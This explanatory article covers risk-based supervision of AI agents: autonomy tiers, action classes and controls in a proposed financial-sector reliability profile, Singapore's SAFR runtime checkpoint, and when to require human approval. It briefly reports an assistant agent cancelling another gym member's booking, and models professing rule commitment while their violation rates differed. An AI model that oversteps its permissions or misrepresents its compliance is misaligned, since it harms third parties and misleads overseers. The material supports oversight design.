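# Supervising AI agents in customer support, legal and financial work according to risk

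## What does it mean to fit an agent's supervision to its setting?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to take actions as well as write text. Companies now use agents to answer customers, draft legal documents and handle payments and loan applications. Fitting an agent's supervision to its setting means deciding, for each use, what the agent may do alone and what it must leave to a person, based on the harm a mistake would do there. The same software may therefore have tighter limits in a bank than at a shop's support desk.

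### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to other programs, such as an email account, a customer database or a payment system. A *tool call* is a short structured message in which the model names one of these programs and fills in the inputs, such as an order number and a refund amount of 60 dollars. Ordinary software reads the message, performs the operation and returns the result to the model as text. Some tool calls only read information, such as looking up an order, while others change something outside the conversation. After a refund call, for example, the customer has the money regardless of what the model writes next.

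*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. Suppose an employee tells an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim through the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap and the agent has no information about the cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy, even though nobody scripted that step.

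*How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) distinguishes agents from older automation by who decides the steps. In a workflow, people set the sequence of steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop. Many systems mix the two. For example, an airline's support agent may rebook a delayed passenger or process a refund, but only under rules the airline has set.

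Those rules matter as much as the model does, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) assesses the deployment, meaning one agent as one organisation runs it, with its model version, tools, credentials, rules and responsible owner. An agent that can only read files in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with passwords to a bank's live systems. A vendor's assurance that its agent is safe does not fully cover either case, because the vendor does not decide what the agent can access.

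### Before, during and after the action

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt it during the work, or audit the record afterwards. Developers combine these methods. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how they build such systems, describes a common arrangement in which the agent runs alone until halted by a sign of risk, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence. Handing the case to a person at that point is called *escalation*. The paper also covers approval before every consequential action and review afterwards.

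Much supervision happens before the agent starts. The software developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set boundaries in advance and drafted plans with the agent, as well as watching it run and correcting its output.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that these positions give the supervisor different information. A manager who approves the plan "refund everyone affected by Tuesday's outage" cannot see that the agent will later enter $600 instead of $60. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the manager learns of the action too late to prevent it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for confirmation before irreversible actions. While the agent waits for confirmation, it can continue with any steps that don't depend on that action.

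Approving actions beforehand is also the most laborious kind of supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends matching human intervention to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

People who use agents a lot seem to arrive at a similar approach. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, not as neglect.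 That interpretation is reasonable for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but it is less reassuring for a letter, which can't be taken back once it is sent.

### Four properties of an error

In banking, *operational risk* is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. An agent's operational risk depends mostly on how likely an error is, how much it costs, whether anyone can undo it, and how soon anyone notices.

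It is easy to underrate how much it matters how long an error goes unnoticed, because an agent can keep repeating the error. Suppose a support agent sends 500 emails a day and one in a hundred misstates the returns policy. If someone notices within a day, five customers have wrong information. If nobody notices for 90 days, 450 do, even though the error rate and the harm from each wrong email are the same.

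An error can also do more harm once other systems use the agent's output. Bulycheva and Schmedders cite an example from the consultancy McKinsey in which an agent that processes credit data records short-term debt as income. The mistake is small, but other software then uses the figure to score applicants and approve loans.

Hsu and colleagues sort actions largely by how reversible they are. A draft for a person to read is fully reversible, a message to a customer is hard to reverse, and a wire transfer or a regulatory filing is irreversible. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made by its business customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That figure is probably a poor guide to a support desk, where an agent whose main job is to write to customers will take such actions all day. Software engineering accounted for almost half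 of the calls, and customer service and finance for no more than a few percent each.

### One letter in three settings

Consider a single act: the agent sends a letter that contains a wrong statement.

Suppose a letter from a shop's support desk tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, when the limit is 30 days. The shop can write again and apologise, or accept the coat late and lose its price. It will probably learn of the mistake when she tries to return the coat on day 45.

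In a law firm, an agent might draft a court filing that cites a judgment that does not exist. Opposing lawyers look for such errors and may find this one within days, but the judge may already have read it. Withdrawing the citation would not undo the impression it made, and the lawyer who signed the filing must answer for it. Errors can also cost other people money. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), an Australian lawyer describes AI-written letters from opponents without a lawyer that contained so many errors that the firm's own client paid more for the replies.

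The bank's letter refuses a loan because the applicant's income is too low, but the agent misread the income, so both the letter and the decision are wrong. The bank can reopen the application, though the flat the applicant wanted may be gone. The larger problem is that the mistake may go unnoticed. The applicant may never see the figure the agent used, and has some reason to believe the bank about it. The bank sees no loss either, because it never made the loan and so there is nothing to default on.

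Of the four properties, likelihood need not change much between these cases. If the same model writes all three letters from equally tidy records, it may make mistakes about equally often, although in practice legal research and credit files are harder to work with than a returns policy. The other three properties change a lot, but not together. For example, the court error is discovered quickly but still does damage, while the loan error is easier to correct in principle but much easier to miss.

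For this reason, labeling both law and banking "high risk" doesn't help much in choosing supervision. A lawyer's check before filing suits the first case well. A bank could likewise have a person read each refusal before it goes out, but it would also need to audit refusals that nobody complained about. For the coat, reading a sample of sent emails each week might be enough.

### What a profile is

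Somebody has to write these choices down in a *profile*, which states what an agent in one deployment may do, must not do and must pass to a person, and how the organisation monitors it. The shop's profile might let the agent read orders, answer questions about them and refund up to a fixed sum, but require it to hand over any customer who mentions an injury. Hsu and colleagues propose a formal version for financial firms, the Agent Reliability Profile, which also includes test evidence.

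The same firms also use the word "profile" in other ways. Some products for building agents offer a "behavior profile", a group of settings that applies under a certain condition, such as when the customer is on the telephone or pays for a premium service. It mostly changes the agent's tone, the length of its replies or how it handles a channel. A supervisory profile sets limits on all these variations, so if a telephone setting also gives the agent a refund tool, the supervisory profile has to cover that tool. A customer profile is a record about a person, with details such as purchases, income or past complaints. An agent may read customer profiles as part of its work, and its supervisory profile may list which ones.

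### A young practice, already in wide use

There is no settled standard for writing a profile. Hsu and colleagues, who circulated their own proposal as a working draft in September 2026, found no published standard for stating, in a form an outsider could test, what a deployed agent may do, how autonomously it may act and how it is contained. Public bodies have issued general guidance. For example, the Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers limiting an agent's powers in advance and defining when a person must approve its actions.

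Many organisations don't have even a general AI policy that they could attach a profile to. According to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), 43% of more than 1,300 legal professionals in one survey said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans to write one. Only 9% reported a written policy that the firm enforces.

The figure usually cited for finance comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which found that 52% of the financial firms surveyed were already using agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through several steps on their own. Of all firms surveyed, 29% were still running pilots and 23% were at a more advanced stage. TechCentral (2026), carrying a Reuters report, cited the same numbers in June when the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, called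 for new controls on agents. The survey covered 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026. The firms volunteered and reported on themselves, more than a third had fewer than 50 employees, and the report warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to answer. Newer financial technology companies reported more use (57%) than traditional institutions (45%).

The figure for customer support is higher. Salesforce surveyed 3,075 service professionals in March and April 2026 and reported that 66% of customer service organisations use AI agents, up from 39% in 2025. Salesforce sells such agents, which is a reason for some caution about the reported level of use, though less about the increase.

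Law is further behind in adopting agents. In a Thomson Reuters Institute survey reported in *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal* (Warren, 2026), fewer than 20% of legal respondents said agentic AI was widely adopted in their organisation, and about half said theirs was planning or considering adoption. Across all the professions surveyed, which included tax, corporate risk and government, 15% said their organisation used agentic tools.

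These percentages are not directly comparable because the Cambridge total includes pilots, while Warren's refers to widespread adoption. The settings also overlap. In the Cambridge survey, 74% of financial firms had AI-powered customer support at the pilot stage or beyond, so a good deal of support work takes place inside banks, insurers and payment companies.

Professionals agree on how strict supervision should be for the simplest and most consequential tasks, but disagree about those in between. In a 2024 survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute, more than 95% thought it ethical to trust AI with basic administrative tasks, and fewer than 10% would let it represent clients in court or make final decisions on complex matters. Only 17% of legal professionals were comfortable with AI giving legal advice, while 65% of tax and accounting professionals were comfortable with AI recommending tax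 strategy, although that is not obviously safer.

It is also uncertain whether stricter supervision helps. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that approval requests can lower the quality of review when they come too often or under time pressure, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's worry that the human overseer becomes a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. A bank that requires a signature on every refusal letter would still have to measure whether fewer applicants are wrongly refused as a result.

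## What does a profile contain, and what does it claim?

The most developed proposal for a profile is the Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues designed for financial firms. It comes from a working group at MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that began by running speed tests of AI hardware and software. The profile is based on the idea that evidence about an agent has to refer to a defined context, set of actions and set of controls. The group explained this idea two months earlier in MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the Financial Stability Board. According to the letter, the group includes several banks, and one of its chairs is Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the agency that supervises national banks in the United States.

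### The bounded claim

Every Agent Reliability Profile makes the same kind of claim: this agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated context, for stated kinds of action, with stated controls around it. Hsu and colleagues call this a *bounded claim*, because it stops applying as soon as one of those conditions fails. They write its scope as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where D is the deployment and

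- T is the autonomy tier, a grade for how much the agent does without a person and who takes over when it can't continue;
- O is the operating domain, meaning the use, data, customers and jurisdiction for which the firm has approved the agent;
- A⁺ is the set of action classes the agent may carry out, where an action class is a group of actions with similar consequences;
- A⁻ is the set it must not carry out;
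- C is the control envelope, meaning all the technical and human controls around the agent, taken together.

The issued profile, P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}, combines S(D) with the evidence (E), the minimum conditions the agent must meet (F), the period and events that limit the claim's validity (V), and the identities of the issuer, the deployment and the test method (I).

Although this looks like algebra, Hsu and colleagues deliberately avoid calculating a single score. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a separate proposal for financial firms, does calculate one. It rates an agent's potential for harm from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5, weights its tools by severity, and combines the results. A single score makes it easy to rank a bank's agents, but unlike a list of permitted and prohibited actions, it doesn't specify which requests the payments system should refuse.

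The claim about each part of the scope can also be proved wrong. The claim about the operating domain is false if the agent keeps working after leaving that domain. The claim about actions is false if the agent's passwords and permissions let it do more than A⁺ allows. The claim about controls is false if the firm's documents describe a control that nobody has switched on.

### Autonomy tiers

Hsu and colleagues adapted their tiers from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

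| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but cannot act | No one needs to, because a person does the task | Drafts a summary of an earnings call for an analyst to publish |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each started by a person | The person, throughout | Drafts an email about a fee change, which a bank employee edits and sends |
| T2 | Works through several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person, throughout | Gathers credit and income data for a loan application, and pauses before each change to the bank's records |
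| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | The person, after a handover | Closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalates the rest |
| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds |
| U | Unknown, because the firm has not specified the limits or the fallback | Undefined | |

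U is a status, not a level of autonomy. It means the firm cannot make a reliability claim, so it must fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk.

A firm can't choose a tier just by changing a setting. If it requires approval for every action but its staff approve everything without reading it, Hsu and colleagues class the agent as T3, not T2.

A higher tier is not always more dangerous. Safety at T3 depends on a person who may have stopped paying attention by the time the agent asks for help, while safety at T4 depends on the agent's safe state, in which it has stopped and can do no further damage. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

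The profile also records six facts that the tier leaves out: the sensitivity of the data, the reversibility of the agent's actions, the effect on customers and markets, how many people the agent affects, who is accountable for the whole system, and whether the firm fixes the agent's tools in advance or the agent assembles them as it works.

### The operating domain

Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in financial services. These cover financial crime and compliance (ten), retail banking (eight), lending (seven), markets (six), wealth management (five), payments (four), insurance and treasury work (five combined), and internal functions such as software development (seven). The list is preliminary, and they expect it to grow.

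An agent's use is only one part of its operating domain. Dispute resolution for business customers in Singapore and for retail customers in France would be two domains, because the customers, the law and the consequences of failure differ. Hsu and colleagues therefore standardise only the form in which a firm describes its domain, and each firm has to fill in the content for each agent.

The domain also makes it possible to test whether the agent notices that it has left the domain and stops. Hsu and colleagues call this *boundary detection*. Suppose a bank approves an agent to write market research, and someone asks it to deal with a margin call, a broker's demand that a client add money to cover losses. The agent should refuse, halt or escalate, as the profile specifies. This is harder than obeying a rule such as "escalate every margin call", because the agent has to recognise a situation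 that nobody listed.

### Action classes

The twelve action classes run from reading data to creating other agents.

| Class | Example | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up a transaction | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Reconcile two sets of figures | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo for review | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest how to resolve a case | Fully |
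| A5 Write internally | Add a note to a case | Yes |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case or merge code | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Make a limited transaction | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it raises other risks |
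| A12 Delegate | Create another agent or give it credentials | It multiplies other risks |

The classes are ordered only roughly by reversibility. For example, a bank can unblock a card more easily than it can take back an email, yet blocking a card comes later in the list. Hsu and colleagues also consider consequences, which explains the placement of the last two classes. An agent that can change permissions may be able to give itself every other power in the table.

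The classes are also broad. A7 covers both a reminder about a branch's opening hours and a letter refusing a loan, so how closely a person should check the message must also depend on the operating domain.

A profile lists prohibited actions as well as permitted ones so that it can make exceptions within a permitted class. Actions outside A⁺ are already covered, since an agent breaks its claim if its permissions go beyond A⁺. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that may read code, run tests, draft changes and propose them to colleagues, but must not merge its changes, release them or read secrets such as stored passwords. Without the last prohibition, permission for class A1 would seem to allow the agent to read secrets, because that class covers reading.

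Several agents together can do things that none of them can do alone. One may retrieve a customer's bank details, another may prepare a payment and a third may submit it. Each has modest permissions, but together they move money. The system's profile therefore has to record the combined action, and the firm has to test the agents together.

### The control envelope

Hsu and colleagues catalogue 55 controls in six layers:

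- The model layer has nine controls, such as having the model write out a plan before it acts or refuse work outside its scope.
- The tool layer has ten, including limited credentials and caps on the value, number and speed of transactions.
- The harness layer has eleven. The harness is the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls, so approval steps, logs and a kill switch belong here.
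- The environment layer has nine, such as isolating the agent from live systems and keeping a way to reverse its changes.
- The inter-agent layer has eight, and applies only where several agents work together. One example is a limit on how far a failure can spread.
- The control-plane layer has eight, for agents that staff build on a shared platform, such as a required evaluation before anyone publishes a new agent.

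A profile needs several layers because they fail in different ways. An instruction not to move money works only if the agent follows it. If the firm never connects the payment tool, the agent can't move money itself, even if it ignores the instruction. But it can still give a clerk a wrong account number.

The profile records which controls a firm has chosen and whether they work, but it does not require any particular set. An accurate profile can therefore describe a poorly controlled agent, so the reader has to decide whether the controls are adequate for the job. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's SAFR framework is more prescriptive than the profile about checks on individual actions.

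### Floors

A *floor* is a condition the agent must meet however good its average results are. The coding agent has three floors: it must not attempt any catastrophic action during the test, it must detect the edge of its domain often enough, and it must not leave a tool in an unrecoverable state. If the agent completes 990 of 1,000 tasks correctly but attempts one catastrophic action, the firm can't issue the profile. Testers check the floors before they calculate any graded result.

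How much meeting a floor proves depends on the number of test runs. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in 1% of runs. The chance that 300 independent runs include no attempt is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test would probably expose the problem. If the true rate is 0.1%, the agent has about a 74% chance of passing. At that rate, an agent that handles 500 cases a day would make a forbidden attempt every two days on average. Hsu and colleagues don't specify how many runs a firm needs or how often an agent must detect the edge of its domain.

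### Three levels of assurance

Two profiles can make the same claim on very different evidence. Hsu and colleagues define three levels:

- **Level 1, asserted.** The firm compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent.
- **Level 2, validated.** The firm tests the agent in its own environment.
- **Level 3, verified.** A qualified independent assessor runs and signs the same tests.

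Even Level 1 can reveal a problem, such as a policy that gives an agent read-only access when its password also allows changes. The profile has to show this conflict. It also has to show whether each entry comes from a measurement, a configuration file, a signed document or an owner's statement, or has no evidence behind it.

Level 2 tests include routine tasks, unclear instructions, outdated data, broken tools, slow handovers and commands hidden in documents that the agent reads. The firm repeats the tests because the same agent may act differently on the same task.

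A firm may have better evidence for some parts of the claim than for others, so each of the four axes (autonomy tier, operating domain, action classes and control envelope) gets its own level. The headline level is the lowest of them:

L_headline = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

Suppose a bank pays an assessor to verify an agent's action classes and controls (Level 3 each), tests the operating domain in-house (Level 2), and asserts the autonomy tier without checking it (Level 1). Under the minimum rule, the headline is the lowest of these, Level 1. An average of 2.25 would hide that nobody has checked how much the agent does alone. The bank can't raise the headline by adding evidence about the other three parts.

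A separate *benchmark flag* shows that an independent assessor has also run the agent in a shared test environment, using hidden scenarios that change over time. The results are comparable because every firm's agent faces the same conditions. A good result doesn't raise the headline level, because the shared environment is not the bank's own. Benchmarking is also the most expensive of these forms of evidence, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more technical work before firms can use it.

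*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) had earlier proposed an "autonomy certificate", through which an outside body would set the maximum autonomy for an agent with given technical specifications in a given environment. The Agent Reliability Profile instead lets a firm begin with its own statement and add independent evidence later. That makes it cheaper to cover hundreds of agents, but many profiles may never include independent evidence.

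### When a profile stops being valid

The coding agent's profile lasts for one month, or until a material change to the model, the tools or the controls, whichever comes first. Each profile carries an *invalidation list*, which separates changes that void the profile from changes that need a partial retest and changes that don't matter. A profile normally becomes void if the firm:

- moves the agent into a new operating domain;
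- gives it a more consequential class of action, for instance by adding a payment tool;
- removes a critical control;
- lets agents delegate work in new ways;
- changes the model or the harness in a way that could alter the behaviour it tested.

A new model version is a reason to withdraw a profile, even if it performs better on average, because it may fail at tasks the old version could do. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of small open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. On 500 short programming problems, the newer versions failed between 17 and 40 that the older ones had solved. Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal, such as the model's confidence, that would predict these failures, but none worked well for every task and every update. Many of the signals require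 access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a closed model doesn't have, so in practice it would have to run the tests again.

Those models answered questions and did not act as agents. Kang, Chan Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, came closer to testing what happens when a firm replaces the model inside an agent. They gave three open-weight models the same role description, rules and record of past decisions, then tested them in workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields, where someone pressed them to break a rule. Across 5,760 runs, two of the three possible swaps changed the compliance rate by more than chance would easily explain, by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points. These differences look small because all the models complied most of the time, but the larger one meant a violation rate of 6.2% with one model and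 2.9% with the other.

Asking the agent about its intentions would not have revealed the change, because every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. The same written role and memories also raised compliance by 5.8 points in one model and had no clear effect in the other two. If a firm relies on written instructions as a control, they may therefore work less well after a change of model. The study is limited evidence about ordinary updates, because Kang and colleagues swapped between model families rather than successive versions from one vendor, and used multiple-choice decisions.

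An invalidation list works only if someone notices the change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which a Claude model wrote a database function that passed all its tests, but the function the same model version wrote the next day failed a security-related test. The paper suggests that the vendor silently changed its infrastructure. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure, and a bank would find it just as hard to tell which had happened. An expiry date helps because it forces a retest even when the firm has noticed no change. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which every profile lapses after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it on fresh evidence.

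### From approval to suspension

Hsu and colleagues illustrate the whole process with an agent that handles payment exceptions at a bank. These are payments that the bank's systems can't complete automatically, for instance because an account number is missing a digit.

The vendor's own tests show that the product can reliably reconcile records over several steps. The bank's risk committee prohibits the agent from moving money by itself and requires a person to approve any message to a customer.

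The bank then writes the profile, which places the agent at tier T2 in the payment-exceptions domain. The agent may read, analyse, draft and write to internal records. The profile prohibits moving funds and communicating externally. This is stricter than the committee's policy, which would allow a customer message with approval. The bank tests the agent in its own environment and issues the profile at Level 2.

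The agent might find the missing digit in an earlier payment to the same supplier, draft a correction and propose a note for the case file. A clerk approves the note, and someone else releases the payment. The agent's digital credential refers to its profile, so the payments platform can confirm which deployment is making a request and what it may do. If the agent tries to release the payment itself, a *runtime control* blocks and logs the request. A runtime control checks each proposed action before the system carries it out.

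Then the vendor releases a new version of the model. New versions are on the invalidation list, so the bank knows that its evidence is out of date without waiting for a wrong payment. It suspends the profile until it has retested the agent, and the risk committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

The example leaves open what the agent does in the meantime. Suspending a profile withdraws the claim that the agent is reliable, but Hsu and colleagues return the deployment decision to the risk committee and don't require the agent to stop. Narayanan and Nagaraj's system is stricter because the inventory controls permission to run, so an agent whose model has changed can't work until the firm validates it again. That prevents untested behaviour, but customers may wait longer for their payments while the tests run. If the vendor allows it, the bank could avoid both problems by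 keeping the old version in service and testing the new one separately.

### Why a platform needs its own profile

All of this assumes that a firm knows when it has created an agent. Some firms now give their staff a platform that lets anyone build one. The payments company Stripe reports that its employees built more than 4,000 agents with an early such tool. Many teams wrote similar instructions of uneven quality, and the company found the agents increasingly hard to monitor and maintain. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees build agents on an internal platform called Eliza, according to a case study by OpenAI (2025), which supplies models to the bank.

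Testing 4,000 agents separately would be impractical. If each test took one working day and had to be repeated every month, the work would need about 190 full-time testers. Separate testing would also miss the faults that matter most. For example, if the platform gives every new agent a password with too much access, they all have the same fault, but nobody could tell from a single profile that the cause is shared.

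Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a *Platform Baseline Profile*. Its claims are that no agent on the platform can exceed a certain tier without passing a stated check, that the software makes certain classes of action unavailable, and that no session can reach data outside its authorised context. A rule at Stripe shows why the last claim needs a platform-wide control. An employee with permission to see two unrelated customers' data must not combine the data in one analysis. Checking the employee's permissions would not prevent this, so the platform has to control what each session can see.

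Each agent built on the platform still has its own profile, which refers to the platform's profile and inherits the platform's controls. A bank could pay for independent verification of the platform once, then generate Level 1 profiles for most of the agents automatically and test only the riskier ones. The platform's profile covers only containment. It gives no evidence that an agent's analysis is correct, and a weak agent can still give an employee bad advice even if the platform strictly limits what it can do.

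Because the platform's claim covers every session, one counterexample disproves it and voids every profile that depends on it. This is the right result if the shared control has failed, but it could leave a bank with thousands of agents and no valid claim about any of them. Hsu and colleagues list this concentration of risk among the limits of their proposal, along with the lack of a proven way to attack-test so many agents.

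### Admitted limits and what lies outside the claim

Each profile is evidence about one moment. Monitoring and expiry dates reduce how long a firm relies on old evidence, but some risk remains between tests. The tests also can't reproduce everything that happens in live use. Some firms may struggle even to begin, because they can't list every tool an agent can reach through their older systems. Hsu and colleagues recommend close scrutiny of such deployments, whatever tier the firm claims.

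At Levels 1 and 2 the firm assesses itself, and it has reasons to be lenient. A lower tier looks safer to a regulator, and a vendor's update causes less trouble if the firm decides that it could not "alter tested behavior". Hsu and colleagues try to counter this by treating claims without evidence as unprofiled and by checking how people actually use the agent, but they don't yet know whether these measures are enough. Independent assessors would help, though nobody has settled who qualifies as one or how to manage conflicts of interest. Hsu and colleagues argue that having a non-profit sponsor, MLCommons, reduces commercial conflicts in the proposal itself. It probably does, but many of MLCommons' members are technology companies, and some of them develop and sell AI products.

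The largest gap is the lack of field results. The payment-exceptions agent and the coding agent are illustrations and don't come from a real bank. Hsu and colleagues plan to check first whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Firms would then write profiles for live agents, measure the cost and see whether they learn anything new from the tests. It is not yet known whether a good profile predicts fewer incidents, and the plan allows for stopping if profiles prove too expensive or don't help anyone make decisions.

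The Agent Reliability Profile covers operational reliability and leaves fairness, consumer compliance, explainability, data governance and cybersecurity to other frameworks. An agent can therefore be reliable in the profile's sense and still treat customers improperly. For example, a loan agent could stay inside its domain, attempt nothing forbidden and pass every floor, yet turn down one group of applicants more often than it should. The profile would still be accurate, even though the bank might be breaking the law.

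Hsu and colleagues think their method could work outside finance, but experts in each field would need to define the operating domains. A shop could borrow from the entries for customer service chat and complaint handling in retail banking. A law firm would have less to start from, because none of the 52 uses is legal work for clients. The closest action class to a court filing is a regulatory filing. Lawyers would have to decide which courts and kinds of case the domain covers, and how much harm a false citation would do in each.

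## When should an agent have to ask a person first?

A profile sets general limits. Software must apply them to each action an agent proposes, such as a refund or a payment, by letting it through, stopping it or holding it for a person. On 3 July 2026, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a design for this step. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists eight companies that helped to develop it, including JPMorganChase, HSBC and Visa.

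### One payment through SAFR

SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the checkpoint works from a single structured record, the *governance envelope*. This contains what the agent intends to do, why, and the evidence for it. Suppose a bank's treasury agent proposes to pay a supplier $4,800. The envelope would contain the payment details, the reason (an invoice is due) and the evidence (the invoice and a matching purchase order). Four components then deal with it:

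1. The *agent identity* component checks that the request comes from an agent in the bank's register. Nothing else happens until this check succeeds.
2. The *controls repository* is the bank's rulebook. It supplies the rules for this payment, which may come from the law, the bank's policies, the terms of a product or a customer's instructions. One rule might allow payments of up to $5,000 to approved suppliers.
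3. The *disposition engine* compares the payment with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, execute, or execute and observe.
4. The *audit log* stores the proposal, the rules applied and the outcome. The system can add entries to the log, and any change to an old entry leaves a trace.

If the supplier isn't on the approved list, the engine might deny the payment. If the supplier's account number has changed since the last invoice, which can be a sign of fraud, the engine might escalate the payment and hold it for a person. If everything matches, the payment goes out. For the first payment to a new supplier, the bank might choose "execute and observe", which sends the payment but flags it for monitoring. These rules are examples, and each institution writes its own.

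The checkpoint can enforce only what the rules cover. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a law firm's commentary, compares the checkpoint to the "four-eyes" principle, under which a second person approves a transaction, except that code does the approving. Unlike a person, who may notice that an invoice looks forged, the code will pass a forged invoice for $4,800 unless the bank has added a check for forgery.

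A bank can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. The agent can produce the governance record itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the calls that an existing agent makes to other systems. A gateway seems safer if the agent might act without producing the record, provided every call must go through it.

An incident in Melbourne shows why it matters where a control is placed. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and could not restore it. The gym presumably never meant to let members cancel each other's bookings, but its system did not check who was cancelling. Microsoft likewise argues that a control that an agent can influence can't guarantee what the agent will do.

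SAFR is not binding. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum still advises firms to expect questions about it in inspections, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape the regulator's conversations with firms. This prediction comes from a firm that sells legal services, but the precedents make it plausible.

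### When asking pays

The disposition engine needs a rule for when to escalate. The Financial Stability Board has called on financial firms to set such triggers, and the simplest is an *approval threshold*, the level of risk above which the agent must get a person's approval before acting. A firm can work one out by comparing what a review saves with what it costs. Let

- p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong;
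- L be the loss if a wrong action goes ahead;
- c be the *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that a human reviewer stops;
- k be the cost of the review, including the delay.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. With a reviewer, the expected loss falls to (1 − c) × p × L, but the firm also pays k. Asking therefore pays when

c × p × L > k, or equivalently L > k / (c × p).

The following examples use invented numbers.

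| Action | p | c | k | Ask when the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, careful reviewer | 2% | 70% | $3 | $214 |
| Refund, hurried reviewer | 2% | 20% | $3 | $750 |
| Transfer, careful reviewer | 0.1% | 70% | $15 | $21,429 |
| Transfer, hurried reviewer | 0.1% | 20% | $15 | $75,000 |

A shop should have its agent ask a person about refunds above $214 if the reviewer is careful, but only above $750 if the reviewer is hurried. A hurried reviewer stops fewer mistakes, so a $3 review is worth paying for only on larger refunds.

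With an irreversible transfer of $50,000, an error is twenty times less likely than with a refund, and a review costs five times as much. But the sum is so large that a careful review saves $35 on average and costs $15. If the reviewer hurried, the review would save only $10, and by this rule the bank should send the money without asking anyone. It would be better to improve the review. If a phone call to the supplier costs $25 and catches 95% of errors, it saves $47.50 on average.

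L depends on whether the firm can undo the action. Suppose the shop recovers, on average, 60% of the money it wrongly refunds. A mistaken refund of $500 then costs it $200, and with a careful reviewer the refund threshold rises from $214 to about $536. The bank can't recover any of its transfer, so L is the full $50,000.

Reviewers also reject actions that were correct. If f is the chance that a reviewer rejects a correct action and G is the cost of doing so, asking pays when

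c × p × L > k + f × (1 − p) × G.

Suppose the careful reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct refunds, and each wrong rejection costs the shop $20 in complaints and lost business. This adds an average of $0.98 to the cost of each review and raises the threshold from $214 to about $284. The effect is large because 98% of the refunds the reviewer sees are correct.

### How sure the agent must be

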